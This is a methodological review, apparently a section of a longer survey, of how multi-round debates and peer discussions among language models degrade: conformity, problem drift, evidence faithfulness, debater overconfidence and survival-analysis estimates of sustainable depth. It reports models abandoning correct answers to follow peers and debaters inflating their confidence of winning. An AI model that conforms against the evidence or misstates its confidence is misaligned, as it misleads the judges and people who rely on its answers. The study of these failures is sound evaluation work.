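| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| 1 of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

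With four further groups included, all ten did worse on CommonsenseQA after discussion, seven did worse on MMLU, and four did worse on GSM8K. The standard errors are mostly one to four points, so many of the small changes could be noise, but a fall from 40% to 28% is not. Having a strong model in the group did not reliably prevent a decline. The MMLU score fell by seven points when one GPT-4o-mini was grouped with two Mistrals, but rose by three when it was grouped with two Llamas.

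Overall, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell, but this doesn't show that a right answer was more likely to become wrong than a wrong answer was to be corrected. If 80 of 100 answers start out right, and 10% of the right answers become wrong while 10% of the wrong ones are corrected, the group loses eight right answers and gains only two.

A model was more likely to give up a right answer when fewer of its peers agreed with it. The evaluator should therefore estimate *a* separately for models with no, one or two peers who agree with them. Models that kept a right answer in the first round were also more likely to abandon it in the second. If *a* rises from 10% to 15% while *b* stays at 15%, the resting point drops from 60% to 50%, and a forecast based on the first round will be too optimistic.

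Telling the models that they would be rewarded only for correct answers did not help, and in many cases they abandoned more of their correct answers than before.

When models adopt the majority's answer, their individual accuracy can change even though the accuracy of a majority vote stays the same. Suppose three models are each right 60% of the time, independently, and after one round all of them adopt the majority's answer. At least two of the three are right 64.8% of the time, so individual accuracy rises from 60% to 64.8%. But a majority vote before the discussion would also have scored 64.8%, so the group has gained nothing. If the models are right only 40% of the time, adopting the majority's answer lowers their accuracy to 35.2%. An evaluator who reports only individual accuracy would conclude that discussion helped in the first case and hurt in the second, although it only spread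 the majority's answer in both.

### Discussion against revising alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, copies of Qwen discussed GSM-Hard problems and voted on the answers. The vote's accuracy rose in every round of discussion and ended at 58.8%, compared with 25.6% for a single first answer. But it reached 61.0% in the control condition, where the copies revised their answers alone.

| GSM-Hard, after the last round | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
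|---|---|---|
| Qwen, discussion | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen, revising alone | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama, discussion | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama, revising alone | 32.2% | 41.0% |
| Ministral, discussion | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| Ministral, revising alone | 37.3% | 48.3% |

Discussion made the individual Qwen and Llama models more accurate but their votes less accurate, though the drop in Llama's vote accuracy was not statistically significant. Voting added seven points to the average accuracy of Qwen's copies when they worked alone, but fewer than three after discussion, because by then the copies were making the same mistakes.

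Ministral's vote scored 27.7% on the first answers, 18.3% after one round of reading each other's solutions and 20.7% after two. Its loss rate rose from 55.5% to 70.0%. Conformity can't be the main explanation, because the Ministral models adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for Qwen. In 100 trials, the group failed after discussion but succeeded when its members revised alone. In 56 of those trials, most of the ten first answers were right, so following the majority would have given the right answer.

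In another control, Ministral read solutions to unrelated problems instead of its peers' solutions, and its vote scored 31.3%. Adding irrelevant text therefore accounts for 17 of the 28 points between revising alone and discussion. The model seems to do worse when its prompt fills up with other text, whatever the text is about. It also wrote more as it did worse, using a third more tokens in discussion than in solo revision on GSM-Hard and nearly twice as many on MMLU-Hard. Qwen and Llama also scored lower in discussion than when revising alone on MMLU-Hard, but they wrote less, so longer output is not a general sign of decline.

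A preliminary run with the larger Qwen2.5-32B shows that a low loss rate isn't enough to make discussion work better, either. Its loss rate in discussion was zero, yet its vote scored 58.6%, compared with 63.0% for revising alone. The copies had stopped finding new correct answers in discussion, and at least one had the right answer on 59.9% of the questions afterward, compared with 70.0% when they revised separately.

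### How much of the agreement comes from argument

Models that end up agreeing may have persuaded each other, copied each other or reached the same answer independently on a second attempt. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) separates these explanations. Seven models, each from a different provider, judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then over three more rounds. In those rounds, each model saw the other six models' verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. The correct verdicts were determined by running the code against a full set of tests.

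On the 291 pieces of code for which every verdict was readable, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round, then to 98.6% and 99.3%. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In the first round, 96.3% of the changes of verdict were towards the majority that the model had been shown.

Shu then repeated the first round under other conditions, and 280 pieces of code had readable verdicts in all of them.

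| What the models saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| No peers, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | about 90% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | about 94% |

Of the 51-point rise in agreement, 40 points appeared without any contact between the models. Seeing the others' verdicts added about six more, and seeing their reasons added another four, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 8.1. So argument caused less than a tenth of the rise. Even that may be an overestimate, because adding reasons also makes the prompt longer. But the excerpts were only 400 characters long, and fuller arguments might have had more effect.

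The condition with random verdicts shows that peers affect which way models change their verdicts more than how often they change them. The share of verdicts that changed was about the same in every condition, between 10% and 12%. But when models were shown random verdicts, about 90% of the changes went towards the random majority, which pulled some models away from the verdict they would otherwise have shared.

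Discussion also removed disagreement that could have helped flag wrong answers. Before discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no model dissented on any of them. An evaluator who wants to use disagreement to decide which answers a person should check is therefore better off using the models' first, independent answers. Disagreement can sometimes survive discussion and remain informative, though. In the legal discussions of *L-MAD*, which ended in a vote, mid-tier models were right on about 70% of unanimous decisions and 48% of split ones.

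The main weakness of Shu's study is that it dropped a piece of code as soon as one model gave an unreadable verdict, which happened mostly in contested cases. Of the cases dropped in the first round of discussion, 31% had started with a four-to-three split, compared with 4% of those kept. The remaining cases were easy and left little room for discussion to improve accuracy. Comparing the first verdicts on all 600 cases with later verdicts on only the cases that remained would also have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points. Shu avoided this by following the same cases throughout. Evaluators of long discussions should do the same, because more cases can drop out with each extra round.

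### Where longer discussion helped

The best evidence for going beyond two rounds comes from *When Order Matters*. In a pilot on 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, accuracy rose from round one to round four and then levelled off. The main experiment therefore used four rounds and tested ten pairings of a stronger and a weaker model on four benchmarks. Groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one scored 66.4% when the stronger model spoke last and 68.8% when it spoke first. The stronger models scored 62.3% alone, and the weaker ones scored 41.3%.

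Voting alone could hardly have produced this result. Two copies of the same weaker model, run without random sampling, would usually give the same answer and outvote the stronger model, so the score would have been close to 41%. The weaker models must often have switched to better answers during the discussion, and the group sometimes found correct answers that the stronger model had missed. When the two sides started with different answers and one side's answer prevailed, it was the stronger model's 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first, but only 58.8% if it spoke last.

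However, each discussion used twelve responses, and the study did not test the stronger model with twelve attempts of its own. The gain over its single answer may partly come from trying again, as it did for Qwen on GSM-Hard. The pilot is also small, and its first round already includes some discussion because the models speak in turn. Still, it shows that accuracy can keep rising past the second round on hard questions.

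*L-MAD* found that discussion often helped models decide whether a statement follows from articles of the Japanese Civil Code. With three copies of Qwen3-8B, discussion followed by a vote scored 89.4%, compared with 83.0% for a vote among three independent answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, discussion lowered the score from 73.1% to 68.5%. *L-MAD* also varied the number of models from two to five and the number of rounds from one to five. Adding models helped slightly, but adding rounds lowered accuracy.

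In one example, three models judged the statement that someone who holds land as security for a loan pays the land's management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three correctly accepted it in the first round. In the second, one objected that the article on these costs doesn't contain the exception, the other two agreed, and the group rejected the statement. Stopping as soon as all the models agreed would have kept the correct answer, but it would also make unanimous mistakes final.

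The experiment's design may explain part of the decline. The models had access to only the two most recent turns, so in a longer discussion they could no longer see the arguments that had led them to the right answer. Repeating the five-round condition with the full transcript would show how much of the decline comes from this missing context rather than from the extra rounds themselves.

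## Measuring consistency, confidence and relevance in the transcript

A judge can reach the right verdict even if both sides repeated themselves for four rounds, or if nobody noticed that the winner contradicted its opening statement. Verdict accuracy doesn't measure these faults, although they might be early signs that further rounds will do harm. An evaluator can count them turn by turn, but the counts are useful only if they match what careful readers find and are related to wrong verdicts.

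### What to score

To prepare a transcript, a person or a model splits each turn into individual claims and notes who made each one and in which round. Most of the scores below are counts of these claims.

| Score | What the scorer looks for | What should not count |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Two claims by one debater that can't both be true | Openly correcting an earlier mistake |
| Concession | A debater accepts an opponent's claim or gives up its answer | Silence after the opponent's last speech |
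| Repetition | A claim the same debater made before | Restating the assigned answer, or a point the opponent ignored |
| Unsupported claim | A claim that nothing in the source material supports | A calculation or inference from supported claims |
| Departure from the question | A claim that wouldn't affect the answer even if true | A step towards a relevant claim |
| Confidence gap | A difference between the confidence a debater states openly and privately | Arguing firmly for an assigned side |

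A debater should not lose marks for defending the answer the experimenter assigned it. The scorer should therefore compare a debater's claims only with its other claims in the same debate, not with the answer it gives when asked alone. Contradictions with that answer would mostly show which debater had to defend the wrong side. In peer discussion, where models are free to switch answers, a switch should count toward the loss and correction rates, not as a contradiction.

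Contradictions are hard to count in long debates because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the transcript. If a debater makes four claims a turn, there are 48 pairs of claims from different turns after three rounds and 1,056 after twelve. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of pairs would report, on average, about 0.5 contradictions in the short debate and 11 in the long one, even if the debater was consistent throughout. A person should therefore confirm each flagged pair, especially if the evaluator wants to record when the first contradiction occurs.

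A concession can be partial or complete. A debater who admits that one study is flawed but still maintains that the drug works makes the debate more informative, whereas giving up its answer ends the debate. Unanswered points should be counted separately from concessions. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, told their debaters that dropped arguments count as conceded, but under a word limit this rule rewards a debater for raising more points than its opponent has room to answer. Their requirement that rebuttals quote the exact claim they answer is worth copying because it makes it easy to trace which points received a reply.

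### Checking the scorer against people

Two people should label the same turns independently, without seeing the automatic labels. The evaluator can then report how often the two agree, what share of the scorer's flags are right (*precision*) and what share of the real faults it finds (*recall*). The sample needs as many late turns as early ones, because a scorer may make more mistakes as the transcript grows, and those mistakes would look like decay in the debate.

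People may not agree enough for their ratings to serve as a standard. In *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), ten people rated 30 items in Korean and three rated 200 items in English, scoring how faithfully a model's reasoning followed the evidence on a five-point scale. Agreement, measured by kappa, was at most 0.018 in either group, hardly better than chance. Two people were in both groups, and their average ratings shifted by −0.8 and +1.4 points from one set to the other.

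The English raters agreed more when asked only whether the reasoning contained an unsupported claim. Kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.15 to 0.58 on this yes-or-no question, compared with −0.01 to 0.03 on the five-point scale. An evaluator should therefore ask narrow yes-or-no questions about single claims instead of asking for an overall rating. Shin had planned to compare the automatic score with the human ratings but dropped the comparison because the ratings were too unstable, which leaves the score unchecked against human judgment.

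### Drift from the problem

*Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025; published at a conference in 2026) is the largest study of long discussions going wrong. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, each playing a different expert, discussed a problem for seven rounds and voted on a solution after each round. The models saw only the previous round and the last winning solution.

*Problem drift* sounds like a measure of relevance, but it is defined by the quality of the answer. If *M*(*r*) is the score of the solution after round *r*, from 0 to 1, the change in one round is

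FOCUS(*r*) = *M*(*r*) − *M*(*r* − 1)

The changes in score add up to the last score minus the first, and a negative total means that the discussion drifted. A discussion recovers if its score returns to the level it had before a drop.

| Task | Better after round 7 than round 1 | Worse | Recovered after a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 26.5% | 69.5% | 19.8% |
| Summarizing news | 37.9% | 54.1% | 19.0% |
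| Translation | 13.2% | 69.9% | 8.5% |
| Following detailed instructions | 6.1% | 11.8% | 44.7% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 3.7% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| WinoGrande (filling in a blank) | 6.8% | 8.6% | 39.4% |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra) | 3.8% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 8.1% | 8.7% | 23.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 4.0% | 8.7% | 25.9% |
| ETHICS (everyday morality) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 45.4% |

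The high figures for the three writing tasks should be read with caution. The score for these tasks measures similarity to a single reference text, and any fall, however small, counts as drift. In one example, the models already had a good translation of a German sentence but kept debating whether "statement" should be "assertion" or "claim". Swapping one of these words for another could lower the score without making the translation worse.

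On the multiple-choice tasks, a drop means that a right answer became wrong, so losses have to be compared with gains. On MMLU-Pro, 97 discussions got worse and 45 got better, which gives *z* ≈ 4.4 by McNemar's formula. On GPQA the counts were 59 and 55, which gives *z* ≈ 0.4 and is no evidence of decay. Both *z* values are approximate because the questions came from three random samples that may overlap. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 60.3% after one round to 55.7% after seven.

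In 99% of discussions, the models first agreed within two rounds. Most of the later rounds therefore show how models behave when they have to keep talking after agreeing, rather than how they argue a dispute that needs seven rounds.

#### What readers found

Three doctoral students and five research assistants, all of whom work on language processing, read excerpts from 170 discussions that had drifted. Each excerpt contained the three messages before a drop and the three messages from the round in which it occurred. Readers could name more than one cause.

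| Cause | Excerpts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress, such as repetition or arguing in circles | 60 | 35% |
| Poor feedback, such as excessive criticism or agreement | 45 | 26% |
| Lack of clarity, including overanalysis | 43 | 25% |
| Not doing the task as instructed | 35 | 21% |
| Gaps in knowledge | 28 | 16% |
| Logical errors | 28 | 16% |
| Poor engagement with the other models | 25 | 15% |
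| Language errors | 23 | 14% |
| None of the listed causes | 29 | 17% |

Only one person read each excerpt, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have named the same causes. The readers also saw no excerpts from discussions that went well. Lack of progress may be just as common in those discussions, in which case it would be useless as a warning sign. Lack of progress also can't lower the score by itself, because the score changes only when the answer does. Becker and colleagues suggest that models with nothing new to add start proposing small changes, some of which make the answer worse.

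They also tried to measure relevance directly. They converted each round's messages and the task description into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar the two were. Changes in this similarity had almost no correlation (0.024) with changes in the quality of the answer.

One of their examples suggests why. The models had to decide whether a dresser or a fan was easier to reach, given that Jan dusted the dresser more often. The group correctly voted for the dresser in round one, although one model objected that the fan was *harder* to reach. In round two, all three replaced "easier" with "harder" in the sentence they were supposed to complete, and chose the fan. They had stopped answering the question, but every message was still about Jan, the dresser and the fan.

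#### Detecting and repairing drift

To detect drift without knowing the right answer, Becker and colleagues had the same language model compare the solutions from consecutive rounds. On MMLU-Pro, this detector caught 57% of the drops, but only 15% of its alarms were right. Its overall accuracy was 91%, but the reported rates imply that only about 2% of the comparisons involved a drop, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 98% accurate.

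They tested two remedies, first using the correct answers to detect drift perfectly. In one, an extra model gave the group feedback on how to improve the discussion. According to the abstract, this prevented 31% of drift, but on the reported averages, the number of drifting discussions fell by 19%, from 49.0 to 39.7 out of 373. In the other, the models wrote the bad round again, and the number fell by 27%, to 35.7.

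With the real detector, the results were inconsistent. Feedback almost eliminated the decline for the smaller Qwen2-7B, but mainly because accuracy after round one happened to be lower (40.2% against 42.9%). After seven rounds, accuracy was 39.4% with feedback and 39.2% without. Llama finished higher with feedback (60.1% against 55.7%), but it had also started three points higher. When the models edited a shared draft instead of voting, both remedies made Llama's decline steeper.

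In a supplementary run with the newer GPT-5-mini, 58.9% of MMLU-Pro discussions got worse and 29.9% got better. But none of the 355 discussions stayed right throughout, which is hard to believe of such a capable model and may point to a scoring problem.

### Reasoning that rests on the evidence

An answer can stay right while the argument for it loses touch with the evidence. Shin's *Supported Faithfulness Score* is meant to detect this. A language model splits the reasoning into *N* single claims. A program then compares each claim with every passage of evidence, multiplying their similarity in meaning by 1 if the passage implies the claim and by 0 if it doesn't. Each claim keeps its best result *s*, and the score is the average:

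SFS = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*

Suppose a model makes three claims. The evidence implies the first and third, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, but doesn't imply the second. The score is (0.9 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5.

Shin applied it to GPT-4o, which had to verify 300 scientific claims against research abstracts. In the SocraSynth condition, the models argued for five rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
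|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.156 | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.131 |

Nearly all of this decline happened between rounds one and two, although Shin presents it as a decline over the debate. The score after round five was almost the same as after round two. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score fell from 0.172 in round one to 0.133 in round three. These figures come without margins of error. The score for GPT-4o's whole debate, 0.213, is higher than any of the four in the table, so an evaluator shouldn't mix scores for single rounds with scores for complete transcripts.

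Two checks on the score are reassuring. It is almost uncorrelated with reasoning length, and the conditions ranked in the same order when a different model split the text into claims. However, the second check covered only three conditions, and two random rankings of three items match one time in six.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Shin compared the Supported Faithfulness Score with FActScore, an established measure of factual precision. The debate scored higher than a single answer without debate on FActScore (0.59 against 0.32) but lower on the Supported Faithfulness Score (0.213 against 0.349). The debaters may well have made true claims from memory that weren't in the abstracts.

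#### The bound

Shin also has a theoretical argument that closed discussions must lose touch with the evidence. It uses *mutual information*, written *I*(*E*; *O*), which measures how much one can learn about the evidence *E* by reading the output *O*. Suppose the models see the evidence once, at the start, and each later round depends only on the round before. Then

*I*(*E*; *O*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*E*; *O*ₜ)

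Under the *data processing inequality*, rewriting a text can't restore information that the text has lost. If a drug study had four equally likely outcomes, its result holds two bits of information. If the first answer includes only whether the drug worked, it may hold one bit, and discussing that answer won't recover the other.

The inequality is sound, but it applies to fewer debates than Shin's discussion of AI safety suggests, because it requires that no new evidence enter after the start. The QuALITY debates don't meet this condition, since the debaters could reread the story before every turn and quote new passages. Shin accepts this and proposes a method in which a checker returns to the evidence in every round. That method scored 0.343, close to the 0.349 for a single answer, but its accuracy was lower (48.2% against 58.8%).

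The inequality also applies only to each round's output alone, while a judge normally reads the whole transcript. Adding a round can't remove information from the transcript, so a closed debate leaves the information available to such a judge unchanged. Any loss of accuracy must come from how the judge uses that information.

Mutual information also does not measure how easy the information is to use. In the prime-counting debate, the question already determines the answer, and no round adds new evidence. The debate still helps because it leads a judge with little time to the one number worth testing. Debate was designed to provide this kind of help, and a bound on information does not limit it.

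Shin's most dramatic score, 0.006, is the least informative because it was given to a discussion that ended in a majority vote, where the final output was a verdict of about 30 characters with no reasoning to score. The models may have reasoned well or badly before they voted.

### Confidence that rises on both sides

Prasad and Nguyen had ten language models debate six policy questions. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and wrote down its reasons. The main experiment consisted of 60 three-round debates between different models. In further debates, each model faced a copy of itself.

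| Debates | Average bet after the opening | After the closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, 3 rounds | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model, 3 rounds | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies told their chance was 50%, 3 rounds | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Five of the models, 4 rounds | 49.7 | 58.6 |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two chances of winning must add up to 100%. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong for a single debate. Neither debater had seen the other's closing speech when it placed its last bet, so both could have had good reason to be confident. Over many debates, though, well-calibrated debaters must average 50%, whatever each of them has seen, because half of all debaters win. The actual average was 83.3%, about 33 points too high.

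The four-round test added a second rebuttal and included 28 debates. The average bet rose from 49.7 after the opening to 52.1 after the first rebuttal and 58.6 after the closing, a significant increase (*p* = 0.0006). The models differed widely. The average for o3-mini rose from 53.8 to 72.9, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed fairly steady, and QwQ-32B fell to 32.2 midway, then rose to 58.1.

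This is weak evidence about depth. The other five models couldn't keep to the required format over four rounds, so the test covers only the models that could. The nine-point rise was also no larger than the rise over three rounds. Prasad and Nguyen attribute the low starting point to the choice of models, but the same five models averaged about 73 after the opening in the main experiment. Something else in the set-up must have differed, so only the rise within the four-round debates is safe to interpret.

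The bets are also an imperfect measure of confidence. The winner collected both bets, and the loser forfeited its own. Taken literally, these rules make 0 or 100 the best bet in almost every case, regardless of the debater's real chance of winning. One model reasoned that it should bet the maximum because its copy would do the same. A better rule penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A debater with a 60% chance of winning then does best by saying 60%.

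Prasad and Nguyen had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the debaters' private notes to measure the gap between their bets and their reasoning. In debates between copies of the same model, 86.1% of bets matched the notes, 11.6% were higher and 2.3% were lower. When the opponent could see the bets, 10.3% were higher, so there is little sign that debaters were bluffing. However, about half or more of the notes contained no number, so Gemini had to guess the confidence from the wording, and no human readers checked its guesses.

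Asking debaters to consider why their opponent might win helped more than telling them they faced an equal. With this prompt, the average bet in debates between copies of the same model rose by 3 points instead of 11.

Even an accurate measure of this kind would show how confident a debater is that it will win, not that it is right. A debater defending a wrong answer before a gullible judge may correctly expect to win. After each round, the evaluator should therefore privately ask the debater for the probability that it will win and the probability that its answer is right, then compare the first with the judge's verdict at that debate length and the second with the correct answer.

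### Do the scores predict wrong verdicts?

None of the three studies establishes that consistency, confidence or relevance in the transcript predicts a fall in answer quality. Problem drift can't predict that fall because it is the fall itself. The embedding measure of relevance was unrelated to it. The drift detector has some predictive value, since a drop was about six times as likely after an alarm as on average, but it compares solutions and doesn't assess the arguments.

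No one has properly tested confidence, because policy questions have no reference answers to check it against. Prasad and Nguyen used a jury of six AI judges, but it was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates and favoured the opposition in 71.7%, so they left its verdicts out of their main findings.

Shin's data allow a rough test of whether support by evidence tracks accuracy. Across the 16 conditions, the correlation between the Supported Faithfulness Score and accuracy is about −0.1. One self-correction method scored 0.333 with an accuracy of 21.1%, while the majority vote scored 0.006 with an accuracy of 53.6%. Shin's published averages cover whole conditions, so they can't show whether poorly supported answers are wrong more often within a single condition.

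An evaluator can test any of the scores by pairing each debate that ended in a wrong verdict with one that ended in a right verdict, and counting how often the debate with the wrong verdict has the worse score. With a useless score, this would happen half the time. The debates in each pair must have the same number of rounds and questions of similar difficulty. Otherwise, repetition could seem to predict errors only because hard questions lead to both.

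Even an accurate score for the debaters' arguments doesn't measure the judge's mistakes, such as the faulty logic that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found when they read puzzle debates. The honest side's speeches could earn full marks in such a debate. To catch these mistakes, the evaluator has to ask the judge to explain its verdict, then check that explanation in the same way for claims that contradict the transcript and objections the judge never considered.

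## Estimating how many rounds an exchange can sustain

An evaluator can define how many rounds an exchange can sustain as the last round that improves the judge's accuracy, the last round before accuracy falls, or the last round before individual debates start to go wrong. Suppose a judge's accuracy after rounds one to six is 70%, 76%, 78%, 78%, 77% and 72%. Accuracy stops improving after round three and starts to fall after round four, but individual debates may start to go wrong much earlier. For example, the six-point gain in round two could occur if the judge's verdict changed from wrong to right in 10% of debates and from right to wrong in 4%.

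### When another round stops helping or starts to harm

Evaluators usually look for where the curve flattens. *When Order Matters* settled on four rounds this way. In *RedDebate* (2025), where models discuss prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, the error rate levelled off after the third of five rounds if the models could keep lessons from earlier discussions.

A flat curve from a small sample is weak evidence, however. If 10% of answers change between two rounds, a test on 50 questions has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it could easily miss a real gain of five points. The pilot for *When Order Matters* used 50 questions, though averaging over several pairings of models narrows the margin somewhat. To show that more rounds no longer help, the evaluator has to choose the smallest gain that would justify another round and check that the measured gain plus the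 margin of error is below it.

Testing for harm requires the paired comparison of right and wrong answers described earlier. Each round should be compared with a fixed early round instead of the round just before it, because a loss of one point per round is nearly invisible between neighbouring rounds but adds up to six points over six rounds.

### Defining sustainable depth

*Sustainable depth* is the largest number of rounds at which a chosen quality measure stays within a tolerance. To turn this into a procedure, the evaluator fixes three things before collecting data: the measure, the lowest acceptable value (the floor) and the level of confidence. If *L*(*k*) is the lower confidence bound on the measure after round *k*, then

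sustainable depth = the largest *d* for which *L*(*k*) ≥ floor at every *k* from 1 to *d*

Using the lower bound instead of the estimate requires the evaluator to show that a longer exchange keeps the loss of accuracy within the tolerance before calling it sustainable. In the earlier example of 400 debates, accuracy fell by six points between rounds two and six, and the margin of error put the fall between 2.4 and 9.6 points. Under a tolerance of eight points, the observed fall would be acceptable, but a fall of 9.6 would not, so the evaluator can't call six rounds sustainable.

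If the floor depends on a reference round, that round also has to be fixed beforehand. The best round in the data is a poor choice because its score is partly due to luck, so every other round looks like a decline. Checking the rounds in order and stopping at the first one that misses the floor also needs no correction for multiple comparisons, since a round can pass only if all the earlier ones did.

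### Survival analysis

The measure can be accuracy or the share of exchanges that have not yet failed. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, estimates this share even when some exchanges end before failing.

The evaluator first defines the *event*, meaning what counts as a failure. In judged debate, it could be the first round after which a previously right verdict is wrong. Exchanges that start out wrong can't fail in this sense, so the evaluator leaves them out and reports them separately. The *hazard* of a round is the chance that an exchange fails in it, given that it has not failed before:

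hazard = failures in the round / exchanges still running without a failure at its start

An exchange that ends without failing is *censored*: it lasted at least that long, but nobody knows when it would have failed. It counts in the denominator for the rounds it took part in and then drops out. The share surviving to the end of round *t* is the product of the chances of getting through each round:

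*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ)

This is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to conversations of up to ten turns and counts the first turn with a low safety score as the failure.

Suppose 200 exchanges start out right. In round one, 10 fail and another 20 end without failing. Of the 170 left, 17 fail in round two and another 13 end without failing. Of the 140 left, 28 fail in round three.

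| Round | Still running | Fail | Hazard | Survival | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 95% | 92.0–98.0% |
| 2 | 170 | 17 | 10% | 85.5% | 80.4–90.6% |
| 3 | 140 | 28 | 20% | 68.4% | 61.4–75.4% |

With a floor of 80%, the sustainable depth is two rounds. If the evaluator had stopped after round one and assumed that the 5% hazard would stay constant, they would have projected 85.7% survival (0.95³) at round three and wrongly concluded that three rounds were sustainable.

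The margins come from Greenwood's formula, which *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) also uses. If *n* exchanges are running in a round and *d* of them fail, the standard error of *S*(*t*) is

*S*(*t*) × √(sum of *d* / (*n*(*n* − *d*)) over rounds 1 to *t*)

With 100 exchanges and the same percentages, the lower bound at round two would be 78.3% and the sustainable depth would drop to one round. The depth also depends on the floor, which is why the same table gives one round with a floor of 90% and three with a floor of 60%. An evaluator who chose the floor after seeing the results could report almost any depth. If the exchanges include several runs of the same question, Greenwood's formula gives margins that are too narrow, and the evaluator should resample whole questions instead.

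### Failures that are not failures

This measure is very sensitive to noise because a single wrong verdict permanently counts as a failure. A judge that randomly reverses 2% of its correct verdicts each round would fail in 18% of debates by round ten, even if the arguments had no effect (see the compounding formula in the theory section). Requiring two of three fresh copies of the judge to agree that the verdict has changed would remove most of these false failures.

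Technical limits can also cause failures, mainly in late rounds. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* describes peer discussions that exceeded the models' context window, the most text a model can handle at once. The models returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. For one model in groups of seven, between 93% and 100% of final-round answers were empty on three benchmarks. Discussion seemed to score 1.84 points lower than independent sampling, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points when the researchers reran the affected tests with a larger window. In one test, accuracy rose from 24% to 82%. On a hazard curve, the empty answers would have looked like a sharp rise in the last rounds.

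### Exchanges that end by agreement

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes exchanges that ended would have gone on to fail at the same rate as those that continued. This is reasonable if they ended for an unrelated reason, such as a server fault, but doubtful if they ended because the models agreed, since models agree sooner on easy questions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that discussions ending after one round were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer ones. Most of that gap is probably due to question difficulty rather than damage from the extra rounds.

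In the example, the 10% hazard in round two was measured only on the 170 exchanges that were still going. If the 20 that had ended were easier, applying the same hazard to them makes survival look worse than it should. The evaluator can check how much this matters by calculating the extremes. Survival would be 86.5% if none of the 20 would have failed in round two, and 76.5%, which is below the floor, if all of them would have. The finding of two sustainable rounds therefore depends partly on an assumption about how those 20 exchanges would have gone.

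Recording agreement as a neutral ending can also make the estimate too high, because models may agree on a wrong answer. Suppose this happened in 6 of the 20 exchanges that ended in round one. Counting those 6 as failures gives round one 16 failures in total. Survival at round two is then 82.8%, with a lower bound of 77.4%, and the sustainable depth is one round. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' *From Debate to Decision* (2026), 23.9% of the questions on which three models initially disagreed ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

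The remedy depends on how developers will use the exchange. If it will stop at agreement in practice, the evaluator doesn't need to guess what would have happened afterwards and can count the outcomes directly. By the end of round three, 27.5% of the exchanges had failed, 16.5% had ended without failing and 56% were still running. Statisticians call this a *competing risks* analysis, because one outcome prevents the other. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies it to single models answering maths questions under a token limit, where each response ends right, ends wrong or hits the limit.

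Reporting accuracy only for finished discussions can be misleading, because the set of finished discussions changes with the round limit. Suppose 30 of 100 discussions end after round one, and 27 of these are right. Another 20 end after round two, and 10 of these are right. Accuracy among finished discussions falls from 90% to 74%, although the second round added ten right answers and changed none of the earlier answers.

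To measure the effect of length itself, the evaluator can instead force some exchanges to continue after the models agree. This removes the guesswork but changes the behaviour under study, since models with nothing left to dispute may make needless changes, as Becker and colleagues suspected. A modest sample of forced continuations is enough to check the assumption.

### Errors that are later corrected

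Survival can't rise after a failure, even though real exchanges can recover, because it counts only exchanges that have never failed. If a third of the exchanges that had failed by round three were right again by then, 78.9% would be right instead of 68.4%. The first failure matters if someone might act on the answer after any round. If only the final answer matters, the evaluator should count a failure only when the exchange is still wrong at the end, or use the loss and correction rates from peer discussion.

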